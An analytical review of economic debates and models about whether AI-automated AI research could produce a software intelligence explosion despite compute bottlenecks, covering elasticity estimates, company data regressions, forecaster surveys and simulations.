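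They would also need good judgment about which ideas to test. A commenter on Forethought's essay argued that researchers acquire this judgment mostly through contact with frontier experiments, and that it goes out of date as the frontier moves. If so, a shortage of experiments would also limit how well researchers think. Davidson replied that AI systems can learn from everything their copies see. If each step forward takes a thousand experiments, a human expert may follow ten of them closely, while an AI system could learn from them all. This seems right, but it only helps AI researchers learn more from the experiments that are run.

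The most convincing suggestion is to look for other routes to progress. Davidson points out that the CES function describes research as limited by its weakest link, whereas AI researchers may have several ways forward and need only one that works. For example, they could improve the scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Testing a new scaffold on an existing large model takes very little computing power compared with training another one. It is less clear that such improvements could continue for long without better models.

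Davidson also rejects the premise that only large runs are informative. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If these were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed. One reader of Forethought's essay objected that a company can keep its number of tests constant as it grows. Whether it spends $1 million or $100 million on each model, it can put half of its training compute into 500 tests that use 0.1% each. Davidson replied that the largest runs have taken up a growing share of OpenAI's compute since 2015, but wasn't confident of this. The argument is strong only if the number of tests per company fell.

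### Which version of the bottleneck fits the past

Another reader argued that history counts against low elasticities in general. Compute for AI experiments had grown about 100 million-fold in thirteen years, while research labor had grown only 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were strong complements, labor would have become the sole bottleneck long ago and extra chips would be almost worthless, yet companies keep buying more. Companies would also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper, which hasn't happened.

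Davidson found this a compelling objection to the simple model and became more confident that σ is above 0.83. But the objection is much weaker if compute matters only because it determines how many near-frontier experiments companies can run, since that number has not grown by orders of magnitude. Companies would then have to spend more and more on compute just to keep the number constant.

Davidson guesses that research labor grew about a hundredfold over the past decade, or perhaps tenfold after adjusting for duplicated work and the declining quality of new recruits. Suppose labor and experiments began with equal weight and σ is 0.7. After tenfold growth in labor and none in experiments, 1% more labor would still add 0.27% to research effort, compared with 0.5% at the start. Companies would still want more of both, as they do today. So the history of AI makes a low elasticity between labor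 and chips hard to believe, but it doesn't rule out a low elasticity between labor and large experiments. Whitfill and Wu later tested both versions on company data and got opposite results, consistent with this distinction.

### What Davidson's probability refers to

Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%, and calls the numbers very tentative. The estimate is for what might happen once AI systems do the research, and it doesn't include a date. The definition is demanding because it requires effective training compute, which combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without additional hardware.

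At a normal pace of threefold a year, algorithms would need about ten and a half years to improve that much, so the average pace during the explosion would have to be more than ten times today's. With equal weights, the ceiling falls to ten times today's pace when ρ is −0.3 (a σ of 0.77). If σ is any lower, as it is in manufacturing, the explosion that Davidson defines can't happen. If ρ is −0.2, reaching the required pace would take about a thousand times today's research labor, even before ideas get harder to find.

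Eth and Davidson had assumed that σ is exactly one, which Davidson now thinks is probably a bit too high. The difference between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 matters sooner than the essay suggests. The essay describes it as minor until labor has grown about 100,000-fold, but with a thousand times today's labor, the formula already gives 10 times today's pace for ρ = −0.2 and 32 times for ρ = 0. Davidson concludes that bottlenecks probably wouldn't stop an explosion early but could well stop it later, which depends on σ being at least as high as the essay assumes.

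### The slow company and the fast one

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland approach the question through a thought experiment that doesn't use an elasticity. They ask readers to compare three imaginary companies that use the same total compute but very different amounts of labor.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
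| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company that has expanded rapidly | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp is a hypothetical leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI systems have taken over the research, with 200,000 AI researchers who think fifty times faster than people. The comparison leaves out practical details, such as the fact that some training runs take longer than a week.

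Most people expect SlowCorp to achieve much less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar to the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, and adds even more people. So AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, and Greenblatt's best guess is about twenty. Anyone who thinks that losing labor would greatly slow a company but gaining it would hardly help would need to explain why today's level is the turning point. Aliens who think fifty times more slowly than people could have wrongly assumed the same about their own level.

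Greenblatt and Lifland themselves consider one possible explanation, which is that companies might have settled on a balance between labor and compute where losses hurt more than equivalent gains help. Similarly, a wheat farmer who loses 99% of the water for a field loses most of the harvest, but a hundred times the usual water hardly helps. The difference can be large. In a CES function with equal weights and σ at 0.7, cutting labor to a hundredth reduces research effort about 27-fold, while multiplying it by a hundred raises effort only 3.7-fold. It is therefore consistent to expect a severe slowdown at SlowCorp and only a modest gain at AutomatedCorp.

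Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much, because compute has already grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet, an influential 2012 image-recognition network, without AI research getting stuck on either input. As with the similar argument against Davidson's simple model, critics can reply that the number of near-frontier experiments changed much less. One critic suggested imagining that companies had bought all those chips but could never run an experiment larger than AlexNet, in which case the extra compute might well have stopped helping.

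In response, Greenblatt and Lifland proposed that AutomatedCorp aim for a model trained with a thousandth of the compute available to it, and run a thousand times as many tests at close to that size. They estimate that this would set the company back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, the setback would be more than six years, but a company whose research ran ten times faster would make that up in less than eight months. This may be the best answer yet to the near-frontier objection, but it fails if the smaller model is too weak to show which methods work. One critic doubted that any number of tests on models the size of GPT-2 could have led to reasoning models or tool use.

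Another criticism is that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, against 2,500 at NormalCorp, and nobody today would know how to use that many. A company that had developed with so many chips would have automated its testing long ago and would get far more done in a week. The fair comparison is with that company, but the critic who raised this point admitted to having no intuition about how well it would do. AutomatedCorp, with one chip per researcher, would be just as far outside anyone's experience, though it would have fifty years to adapt.

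Critics also expected a lot of duplicated work. A thousand research groups might find the same twenty insights fifty times over. Greenblatt and Lifland answer that even if fifty times as many workers were only as useful as a fivefold increase in speed, the fiftyfold gain in thinking speed would remain. Whether that speed is useful depends on how much researchers gain by thinking longer before each experiment, and one commenter guessed that this gain falls off steeply. The thought experiment can't settle that, but it does put the burden of explanation on anyone who believes that more labor would achieve almost nothing.

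### Lambert and Naam

In March 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicted in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that AI would become central to AI research without setting off an explosion. He expects steeply diminishing returns from running many AI agents in parallel, because similar models produce similar ideas. He thinks the intuition of a few top researchers and the time it takes to run experiments will ultimately limit progress.

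Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design about jobs that only partly benefit from more processors. Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, four of which are spent waiting for test runs. Infinitely fast thinking would shorten it to four days, making research two and a half times faster. But this comparison assumes the four days are fixed, and researchers may find a shorter test or skip the test because they already know the answer. Lambert also expects AI to use existing chips better, allowing more and larger experiments.

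Part of the friction looks temporary. Lambert describes a researcher who can direct three or four agents well but would struggle to find tasks for 300, and that limit disappears if AI systems can direct other AI systems. Trammell thinks methods for coordinating research have usually kept up with the supply of researchers. The wait for experiments is harder to remove, as is human control over compute, which Lambert also mentions. People are unlikely to let AI systems experiment entirely on their own with billions of dollars' worth of chips.

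In September 2026, Naam argued that the feedback loop is several times too weak to sustain itself, partly because it has taken exponentially more resources to keep up the pace of past progress. Naam also sees no sign of acceleration despite the help AI already gives. The best reply to the first point is that AI research labor could itself grow exponentially as algorithms improve. But that works only to the extent that labor can substitute for other resources, above all compute, which is what the original disagreement is about.

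Later evidence fits the second point less well. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that the evaluation organization METR estimated in November that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year as much as they previously would have in two, mostly because of AI assistance. METR considered this estimate substantially uncertain. The industry's stock of chips was also growing fast at the time, so the estimate doesn't establish what would happen if compute were frozen. Naam also concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

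### What researchers and forecasters expect

Epoch AI asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities open-ended questions for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024). They described forming hypotheses as essential but quick, and said coding and debugging take up their time. Two expected AI agents to carry out experiments from plain-language descriptions within five years. Two others expected only modest help, and one participant considered a productivity gain of 20–50% extremely optimistic. The remaining four were in between.

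These forecasts are mainly of historical interest now that AI agents write and run experiments, but the descriptions of research are less dated. If coding takes most of a researcher's time, automating it could save many hours without making any run finish sooner. One participant said that frontier work includes training methods that never worked on small models but do work on large ones. Another possibility raised in the interviews was that AI agents would need a lot of compute, particularly if they ran their own experiments. But Owen didn't ask how much progress the researchers would make with more colleagues and the same number of chips.

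In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) questioned eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, whom it calls experts, and ten superforecasters, who had excelled in forecasting tournaments or on a forecasting platform. The main question was how likely effective compute was to grow, in some two-year period before 2029, by as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, a threefold acceleration. The experts' median answer was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%.

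This question differs from Davidson's because effective compute includes growth in hardware. Both groups thought a sharp acceleration in hardware was unlikely, so most of the speedup would have to come from software. If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithms normally improve threefold a year, algorithmic progress would have to become almost six times faster to triple the overall pace. If training compute stopped growing, it would have to become about seven times faster. Both speedups exceed the ceiling of about five that the CES function gives for σ = 0.7 with equal weights. A forecaster who accepted the manufacturing estimate for AI research should therefore have given an answer close to zero.

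METR also asked how the answers would change if AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only from 20% to 20.5%. When asked to suppose instead that an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained far more doubtful. Such doubt could come from a belief in compute bottlenecks, but the medians can't distinguish this from a belief that ideas get harder to find or that 2029 is too soon.

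The sample was also small and unrepresentative. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and the participants disagreed by orders of magnitude on several questions. METR treats the results as only suggestive. They show that informed people took a large acceleration seriously but didn't expect it, and they identify what evidence would change those people's minds. But nobody in either group had seen AI research done with a thousand times more labor and no additional chips, so their answers don't measure σ.

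*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* concludes that targeted experiments are the best way to make progress on the question. A company could, for example, give comparable research teams very different amounts of compute and see how much the better-supplied teams gain.

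## Statistical estimates from company data

Until a company runs such a trial, the closest substitute is data on a decade of ordinary business decisions. Since 2014, computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers. The more easily a company can replace researchers with chips, the more it should have increased its compute per researcher in response. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses this relationship to make a first direct estimate of σ at leading AI companies.

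### How prices reveal the elasticity

Suppose a company wants a certain amount of research effort as cheaply as possible. It pays a wage w for each researcher and a price p for each unit of experiment compute. It keeps moving money between the two until the last dollar buys the same amount of effort either way. At that point, the extra effort from one more unit of compute, divided by the extra effort from one more researcher, equals p/w. In the CES function, this gives

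γ/(1 − γ) · (L/K)^(1/σ) = p/w

Solving for K/L and taking logarithms turns it into a straight line:

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

The slope of the line is σ. If wages double relative to the price of compute and σ is 2, the company uses four times as much compute per researcher, so compute's share of the budget rises even though compute became cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 0.5, the company uses only about 1.4 times as much, and compute's share falls.

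This method's main attraction is that it doesn't need any measure of algorithmic progress, but it works only if companies minimize their costs and pay market prices.

### Four companies and a lot of guesswork

Whitfill and Wu collected data on DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. Their tables list 27 company-years, although these ranges add up to 25.

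The headcounts come from PitchBook, a provider of business data, and include everyone from researchers to sales staff. This isn't a problem if researchers always made up the same fraction of employees, but that is doubtful for a company like OpenAI, which grew from a research lab into a consumer business. The wage data come from DeepMind's accounts up to 2023 and OpenAI's from 2016 to 2018, with gaps filled from job postings, visa records, news reports and salary websites. The compute prices are based on Epoch AI's data on chip rental and on guesses about which chips each company was using in each year.

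The estimates use training compute data from Epoch AI's database of notable models. A company's figure for each year is the total training compute of the models it released that year, or the previous year's figure if it released none.

Their only data on research compute came from one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company in every year. They call the result their coarsest variable and warn that one of their two estimates could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot.

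### Opposite answers

Both estimates compare each company only with itself over time, so permanent differences between companies don't affect them. With raw compute as the input, σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make labor and compute strong substitutes.

The other estimate replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. The price of an experiment then depends on the size of the flagship model as well as the price of chips, so the regression has to include training compute. The estimated σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18.

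A negative σ would mean that companies use fewer experiments per researcher when experiments get cheaper. No company that minimizes its costs would do that, so the model doesn't allow it. Since the estimate of −0.10 is well within one standard error of zero, the authors read it as zero, which would make researchers and near-frontier experiments perfect complements. Including their uncertainty about the data raises the standard error to 0.42, which allows values up to about 0.7, the manufacturing estimate. Even taken at face value, then, the result can't distinguish a total bottleneck from a fairly ordinary one.

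The authors repeated both regressions with different data and methods (standard errors in brackets):

| Data or method | Company-years | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
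| Adjusted compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar in all cases, but this overstates the similarity for raw compute. The estimate from 2020 onward is less than one standard error above one, and the estimate with adjusted prices is below one.

### What the near-frontier regression measures

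The assumption about research compute causes a more basic problem. Let T be training compute. The near-frontier regression finds the numbers a, s and b that best fit

ln(K/L) = a + s · ln(w/p) + b · ln T

and takes s as the estimate of σ. But the authors set K to T/3, so the left side is just ln T − ln 3 − ln L. Moving the terms around gives

ln L = −(a + ln 3) − s · ln(w/p) + (1 − b) · ln T

Research compute drops out of the equation, leaving a regression of headcount on relative prices and training compute. The estimate of σ is the effect of prices on headcount with its sign reversed, so a value of −0.10 means that, at a given level of training compute, 10% higher relative wages went with about 1% more staff. The estimate describes hiring and contains no information about how many experiments companies ran.

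Taking the result to mean that σ is zero also leads to a contradiction. If researchers and near-frontier experiments were perfect complements, companies would keep the ratio between them fixed. The one-third assumption fixes the number of experiments, so headcount should have stayed constant too. But in the same data, OpenAI and Anthropic doubled or tripled their staff every year from 2022 to 2024. Either the number of experiments grew, or σ is above zero, or the model is wrong in some other way.

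Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, which largely explains why the model appears to fit so well, accounting for 98% of the variation in compute per employee.

The same data can produce these opposite answers, depending on whether the calculation uses the amount of research compute or the number of experiments. Suppose that every year training compute grows 4.5-fold, headcount doubles, and wages rise 40% relative to the price of compute. If research compute stays at a third of training compute, compute per employee rises 2.25-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of 2.25 by the logarithm of 1.4 gives a σ of 2.4. If the calculation uses experiments that grow in step with training compute, their number stays the same. The number of employees per experiment then doubles, while the price of an experiment relative to wages rises 3.2-fold, which gives a σ of 0.6.

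Both estimates rely on the rise in compute's share of spending, but they use different prices, and the data can't show which one is relevant. If it is the falling price of a calculation, companies bought so many more calculations that their spending rose, so compute must be a good substitute for labor. If it is the rising price of a near-frontier experiment, companies spent more because they had no good alternative. As long as research compute is a constant fraction of training compute, steady trends that imply compute and labor are substitutes under one price must imply they are complements under the other.

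When the authors first posted the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, they leaned toward the near-frontier version. They reasoned that if the raw-compute version were right, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the slope. But any error in the figure for training compute affects both sides of the equation, so adding training compute would change the slope even if that version were right. In the later paper, they don't choose between the two versions.

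### Trends, prices and few companies

Prices, headcount and compute have all followed fairly steady trends for a decade, which makes it hard to separate their effects. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives a rule of thumb for explanatory variables that move together. With two such variables, the effective number of observations is the actual number times one minus their squared correlation. In the paper's example, US productivity and the number of American researchers have a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data are equivalent to about three. If relative prices and training compute had a correlation of 0.95 within AI companies, the 27 company-years would be equivalent to fewer than three.

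The reported standard errors allow for similarities between years at the same company, such as DeepMind, but with only four companies this correction is unreliable and usually makes estimates look more precise than they are.

Prices may be a result of the companies' decisions as well as a cause of them. If researchers learn to use large amounts of compute productively, companies will pay them more and give them more chips. The slope would then partly reflect this change in productivity. Economists deal with such problems by using an instrument, something that affects prices but has no other influence on the outcome. Whitfill and Wu chose local wages for skilled workers. This hardly changes the results, but in the near-frontier version the F-statistic, which measures the instrument's strength, is 9.9, just below the customary minimum of 10. Local wages may also not be independent enough, since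 the AI boom has probably raised pay for skilled workers in San Francisco.

### Objections from the forum discussion

The adjusted compute prices in the table match a reply the authors gave on the forum. A commenter pointed out that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper, which chip prices don't reflect. The authors agreed, assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, and found that σ fell to 0.89.

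This adjustment seems incomplete because it changes the price of compute but not its quantity. If algorithms become twice as efficient, useful compute costs half as much, but each chip also supplies twice as much of it. A rough calculation that treats everything as a steady trend shows the effect of adjusting both. In the main estimate, compute per researcher rises 2.58% for every 1% rise in relative wages. For the slope to fall to 0.89, adjusted relative wages must rise about 2.9%, of which algorithms contribute 1.9 percentage points. Useful compute per researcher then rises by 2.58% plus 1.9%, or about 4.5%. Dividing 4.5 by 2.9 gives a σ of about 1.5, so labor and compute are still substitutes in the raw-compute version, but much weaker ones.

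The commenter's point has a larger effect on the theory. If better algorithms increase effective experiment compute as fast as they increase the number of AI researchers, the two inputs grow together and neither becomes a bottleneck. The condition for an explosion is then r > 1, whatever the value of σ. One author accepted this as a reason to change their view. The argument doesn't apply if every experiment has to run at the scale of the latest flagship model.

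Another commenter noticed that the estimates of research compute are far too low. They imply that OpenAI spent about $30 million on it in 2023 and 2024, but the company spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. This may be because the database of notable models covers only final training runs, and according to Epoch AI's spending figures, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on its other R&D compute, not a third as much.

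The authors replied that if the true figure is always the same multiple of their estimate, the error changes the constant in the regression but not the slope. That is correct, and the raw-compute result could also hold if the multiple changed somewhat. The ratio of research to training compute would have to fall 38-fold while relative wages rose tenfold for the true σ to be one rather than 2.58. The near-frontier result is much more fragile because little price variation remains once training compute is held fixed.

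A third objection was that AI companies don't minimize costs as the method assumes. Whitfill agreed that companies growing very fast may face extra hiring costs, and that large buyers may get discounts on chips. If these effects changed over time, they would bias the estimate of σ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with Cunningham and others, calls the 2025 findings inconclusive. That verdict is fair, since the 2025 study makes a low σ between labor and raw compute somewhat harder to believe but provides almost no evidence about near-frontier experiments.

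### What a research budget reveals

A single year's budget is enough to estimate how much each input matters at the current mix, but not to estimate σ. OpenAI reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, so 1% more labor would have cost $7 million and 1% more compute $10 million. If the last dollar spent on each input added the same amount of research effort, the extra compute would have added 10/7 as much effort as the extra labor. Raising both inputs by 1% raises effort by 1%, so compute would have contributed 0.59% and labor 0.41%, in proportion to their shares of the budget.

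Cunningham and colleagues prove that budget shares equal elasticities for any number of inputs, as long as the company minimizes costs. If the company misjudges what its inputs are worth, the shares still reflect its beliefs about their worth.

In the appendix to their essay calling for experiments, Ho and Whitfill refine OpenAI's figures. When they count only research staff but include pay in company shares and a broader set of R&D costs, compute's share rises to about 75%. They use 0.67, the midpoint of the two estimates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same method to R&D in general, where labor accounts for about 70% of spending. If companies divide their spending efficiently, AI research therefore depends on equipment far more than most research does.

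Companies may not divide their spending between researchers and chips in the way that maximizes output. One commenter on Whitfill and Wu's study guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18, even though the company spends more on chips. If this guess is right, labor's weight is about 0.7, and budgets are a poor guide to it. Companies might have good reasons for such an imbalance. They may be unable to absorb new staff any faster, or they may be stockpiling chips to serve customers or to run AI researchers later.

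### Returns to research when compute counts

The budget shares also make it possible to recalculate returns to research, r, with compute included. Earlier estimates left compute out, and Erdil and colleagues themselves name growing experiment compute as an input that studies of software progress might omit.

The researchers estimated returns in four fields by comparing growth in efficiency with the number of people publishing on the subject. The median estimates were 1.1 for linear programming (a method for solving planning problems), 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The 90% range was entirely above one only for the logic programs. The researchers had only one average rate of progress for each field, so they couldn't test whether the model fitted.

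Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers publish both its playing strength and the number of tests they run each day, so research effort can be measured in experiments rather than people. The estimated returns were 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Simply dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55% a year) by that of testing (23%) would have given 2.4, about three times too high. That shortcut is exact only when both have been growing steadily for a long time.

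Ho and Whitfill have to use this quick method for language models because nobody has a detailed record of progress. They use logarithmic growth rates per year. OpenAI's compute grew at 1.3 (3.7-fold a year) and its staff at 0.85 (2.3-fold) after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. For algorithmic efficiency they use 1.1 (threefold), based on language models in general. These figures imply very different returns depending on what counts as research effort.

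| What counts as effort | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labor alone | 1.1 ÷ 0.85 | 1.3 |
| Labor and compute | 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) | 0.96 |
| Labor and compute, with compute then frozen | 0.33 × 0.96 | 0.3 |

If σ is exactly one, the number in the last row must exceed one for an explosion to occur. When only labor is counted, the feedback loop looks strong enough to sustain itself. Attributing part of past progress to the growth of compute lowers the returns to about one. Holding compute fixed then cuts them by two thirds.

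With σ at one, this conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact inputs. The result ranges from 0.2 to 0.4 for compute shares between 75% and 59%. For the result to exceed one, compute's share would have to be below about 16%, or algorithmic efficiency would have to grow more than 30-fold a year. The highest estimate of that growth that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold, which would give about 0.7. Correcting the growth of compute would lower the result, because the figure of 1.3 measures spending, which has grown more slowly than compute as calculations have become cheaper.

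Correcting two other possible errors could raise the estimated returns. First, OpenAI also learns from academic research, where both staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including academia would reduce the growth of effort and so increase the estimate. Second, progress may have sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. If so, the assumption of steady growth is wrong.

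The choice of model matters more than any of these. If σ is above one, the relevant number is 0.96, or about 2 if efficiency grows tenfold a year. If the experiments that matter are near-frontier ones and their number has stayed constant, then past progress was due entirely to labor and the result in the last row returns to 1.3. Any acceleration would still fade, though, if researchers and experiments are complements.

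### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much AI systems would have to help researchers for progress to accelerate on its own. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both grow threefold a year, so returns to research are one. Across models, a threefold increase in training compute goes with about 7 more points on the index, and they assume that a threefold increase in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must raise research effort at least threefold, or about 15% per point.

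To estimate how much AI has helped so far, they compare two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI had no clear effect on productivity at the start of this period. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

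The authors call this a rough calculation, and several of its assumptions could change the answer. The result depends most on the pace of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, returns to research double and the threshold drops to about 7%, below the observed 9%. On the other hand, research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would mean lower returns and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation also assumes that better algorithms help small and large models equally.

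The 9% figure is probably too high. The authors think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate because it comes from the staff's own impressions. It also describes people's productivity, while the threshold refers to total research effort, which includes experiments. If labor has a weight of one third, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, making researchers four times as productive raises research effort only about 1.6-fold. That is 3% per point, well below even the lower threshold. But the 3% is an average over all 16 points, and recent models may have contributed much more per point than earlier ones.

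## The simulation models of 2025

The threshold calculations show whether AI progress would accelerate at a given moment, but not how fast it would become or when it would slow down again. In 2025, researchers published four models that simulate progress after AI systems take over much or all of the research. Three of them hold computing power fixed from then on.

### Eth and Davidson: a single feedback loop

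The simplest model is the one that Eth and Davidson published in March 2025. It needs only one number, the returns to research, r. If the supply of AI researchers grows in proportion to the quality of AI software, each doubling of software takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 2, that factor is 0.71. If the first doubling took six months, infinitely many would then fit into less than two years.

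Compute doesn't appear in the formula because, with compute fixed and σ equal to one, it only changes a constant. But Eth and Davidson estimated r by counting only researchers, so they attributed to labor some of the progress that came from extra chips.

Eth and Davidson discuss experiments and training time as separate obstacles. A company may need months to train each new generation of models, however quickly its AI researchers work. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also shorten training runs. That is true, but as with experiments, a company that uses the gain to finish a run sooner can't also use it to train a better model.

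The main criticism concerns the data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models fall both above and below 1, and that they rely on very imperfect measures of research inputs and outputs. Davidson's central estimate fell from 2 in 2022 to 1.2 in 2025, partly because of adjustments for fixed compute.

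### Davidson and Houlden: how fast and how far

The figure of 1.2 comes from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), in which Davidson and Houlden put compute into the equations. In the notation of the theory section, their model is

dS/dt = θ · S^φ · F^λ, with F = K^γ · L^(1 − γ) and L proportional to S

S is the level of software. It differs slightly from algorithmic efficiency, because Davidson and Houlden count S as having doubled whenever an improvement is as useful as having twice as many AI researchers. Experiment compute, K, stays constant. The central values are γ = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.75.

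With compute frozen, the returns to labor are (1 − γ)λ/(1 − φ), or 1.2 at these values. Progress accelerates if this number is above one. This condition is the same as (1 − γ) · r > 1, so the 1.2 already includes a deduction for compute.

The simulation needs four inputs:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to labor with compute frozen | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
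| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Percentage rise in the pace of progress from 1% more parallel labor | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

For the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden suppose that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher and that each thinks 30 times as fast. In their formula, faster thinking speeds up progress 5.5 times (30^0.5), and the extra copies speed it up only another 2.8 times (30^0.3), because they partly repeat each other's work. The combined speed-up is 15 times, while surveys of researchers suggested 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of only 8, since weaker AI systems will probably have found many of the easy improvements by then.

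Their estimate of the returns to labor starts from 1.4, the figure for computer vision. They double it because better training methods make models more capable as well as cheaper, then raise it to 4 for improvements made after training, such as scaffolding. Next they lower it to 3 because experiment compute will stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers will no longer get new, larger hardware on which to look for easy improvements. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to allow for ideas getting harder to find before full automation arrives.

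They acknowledge that their estimate of how far software is from its limits is largely guesswork. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10,000 times as many calculations as a human brain performs while growing up. Better data and learning methods than the brain's could bring gains beyond matching the brain's efficiency. They allow for between 6 and 16 tenfold improvements in total, each equal to about a year of recent progress. In the model, the returns to labor fall steadily to zero as software approaches its limit.

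Davidson and Houlden then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing random values from these ranges many times and running the model with each set. Every run held compute constant. A "year" of progress means the total AI progress, from both chips and software, made in a year at recent rates. Since they attribute half of recent progress to software, software would have to improve six times as fast as it has recently to produce three years of progress in one year.

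In 57% of the runs, at least three years of progress happened within one year, and in 18%, at least ten years did. Davidson and Houlden round these figures to about 60% and 20%, and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

### What the compute assumption contributes

Much of the three-year result comes from the initial speed-up. About 60% of the values drawn for it are already six or more. In a run with median values, software starts out improving at eight times its recent pace and, by a rough calculation, never gets more than about a third faster. Acceleration matters much more for the extreme outcomes. In 12% of runs, ten years of progress fit into four months, which requires software to improve 60 times as fast as it has recently, more than any initial speed-up in the range.

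Davidson and Houlden also seem to deduct too little for compute. They lower the returns by only a quarter, from 4 to 3, arguing that the number of near-frontier experiments hasn't grown. But their equation uses the amount of compute, and gives it the same weight as labor. If compute grew at least as fast as the number of researchers, then under this equation it accounts for at least half of past progress. The returns should then fall from 4 to 2 or less, and to 0.8 or less after the remaining adjustments, so progress would slow down after the initial jump.

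Lowering σ also tightens the assumption. Suppose labor and compute have equal weight today, and σ is 0.83 instead of one. The initial speed-up in the formula falls from 15 to about 7.5. By then labor is so abundant that adding more helps only half as much as before, so the returns to labor drop from 1.2 to about 0.6. The first year would bring a little under two years of progress, and the pace would keep falling. Any σ below about 0.94 turns acceleration into deceleration in this example, and most of the range that Davidson's essay on compute bottlenecks favors, 0.83 to one, lies below that. At the manufacturing estimate of 0.7, the ceiling on research effort would make three years of progress in one year practically impossible.

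### Retraining, data and easy improvements

Davidson and Houlden accounted for training time in a variant of the model. Each time the pace of progress doubles, the company has to use one doubling of software to halve the length of its training runs. This hardly changes the results, because in a typical simulation where progress accelerates, doubling the pace already takes about five doublings of software, and shortening the training runs adds only a sixth.

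In the discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that much recent progress came from using up existing data, above all the internet. Adding AI researchers can't provide another existing source of that size. Davidson agreed that the treatment of data was one of the model's biggest weaknesses, but thought that AI systems could create data aimed at the skills they most need to improve. Creating this data may take a lot of compute, for example if AI systems have to attempt long tasks many times, and the model doesn't account for that.

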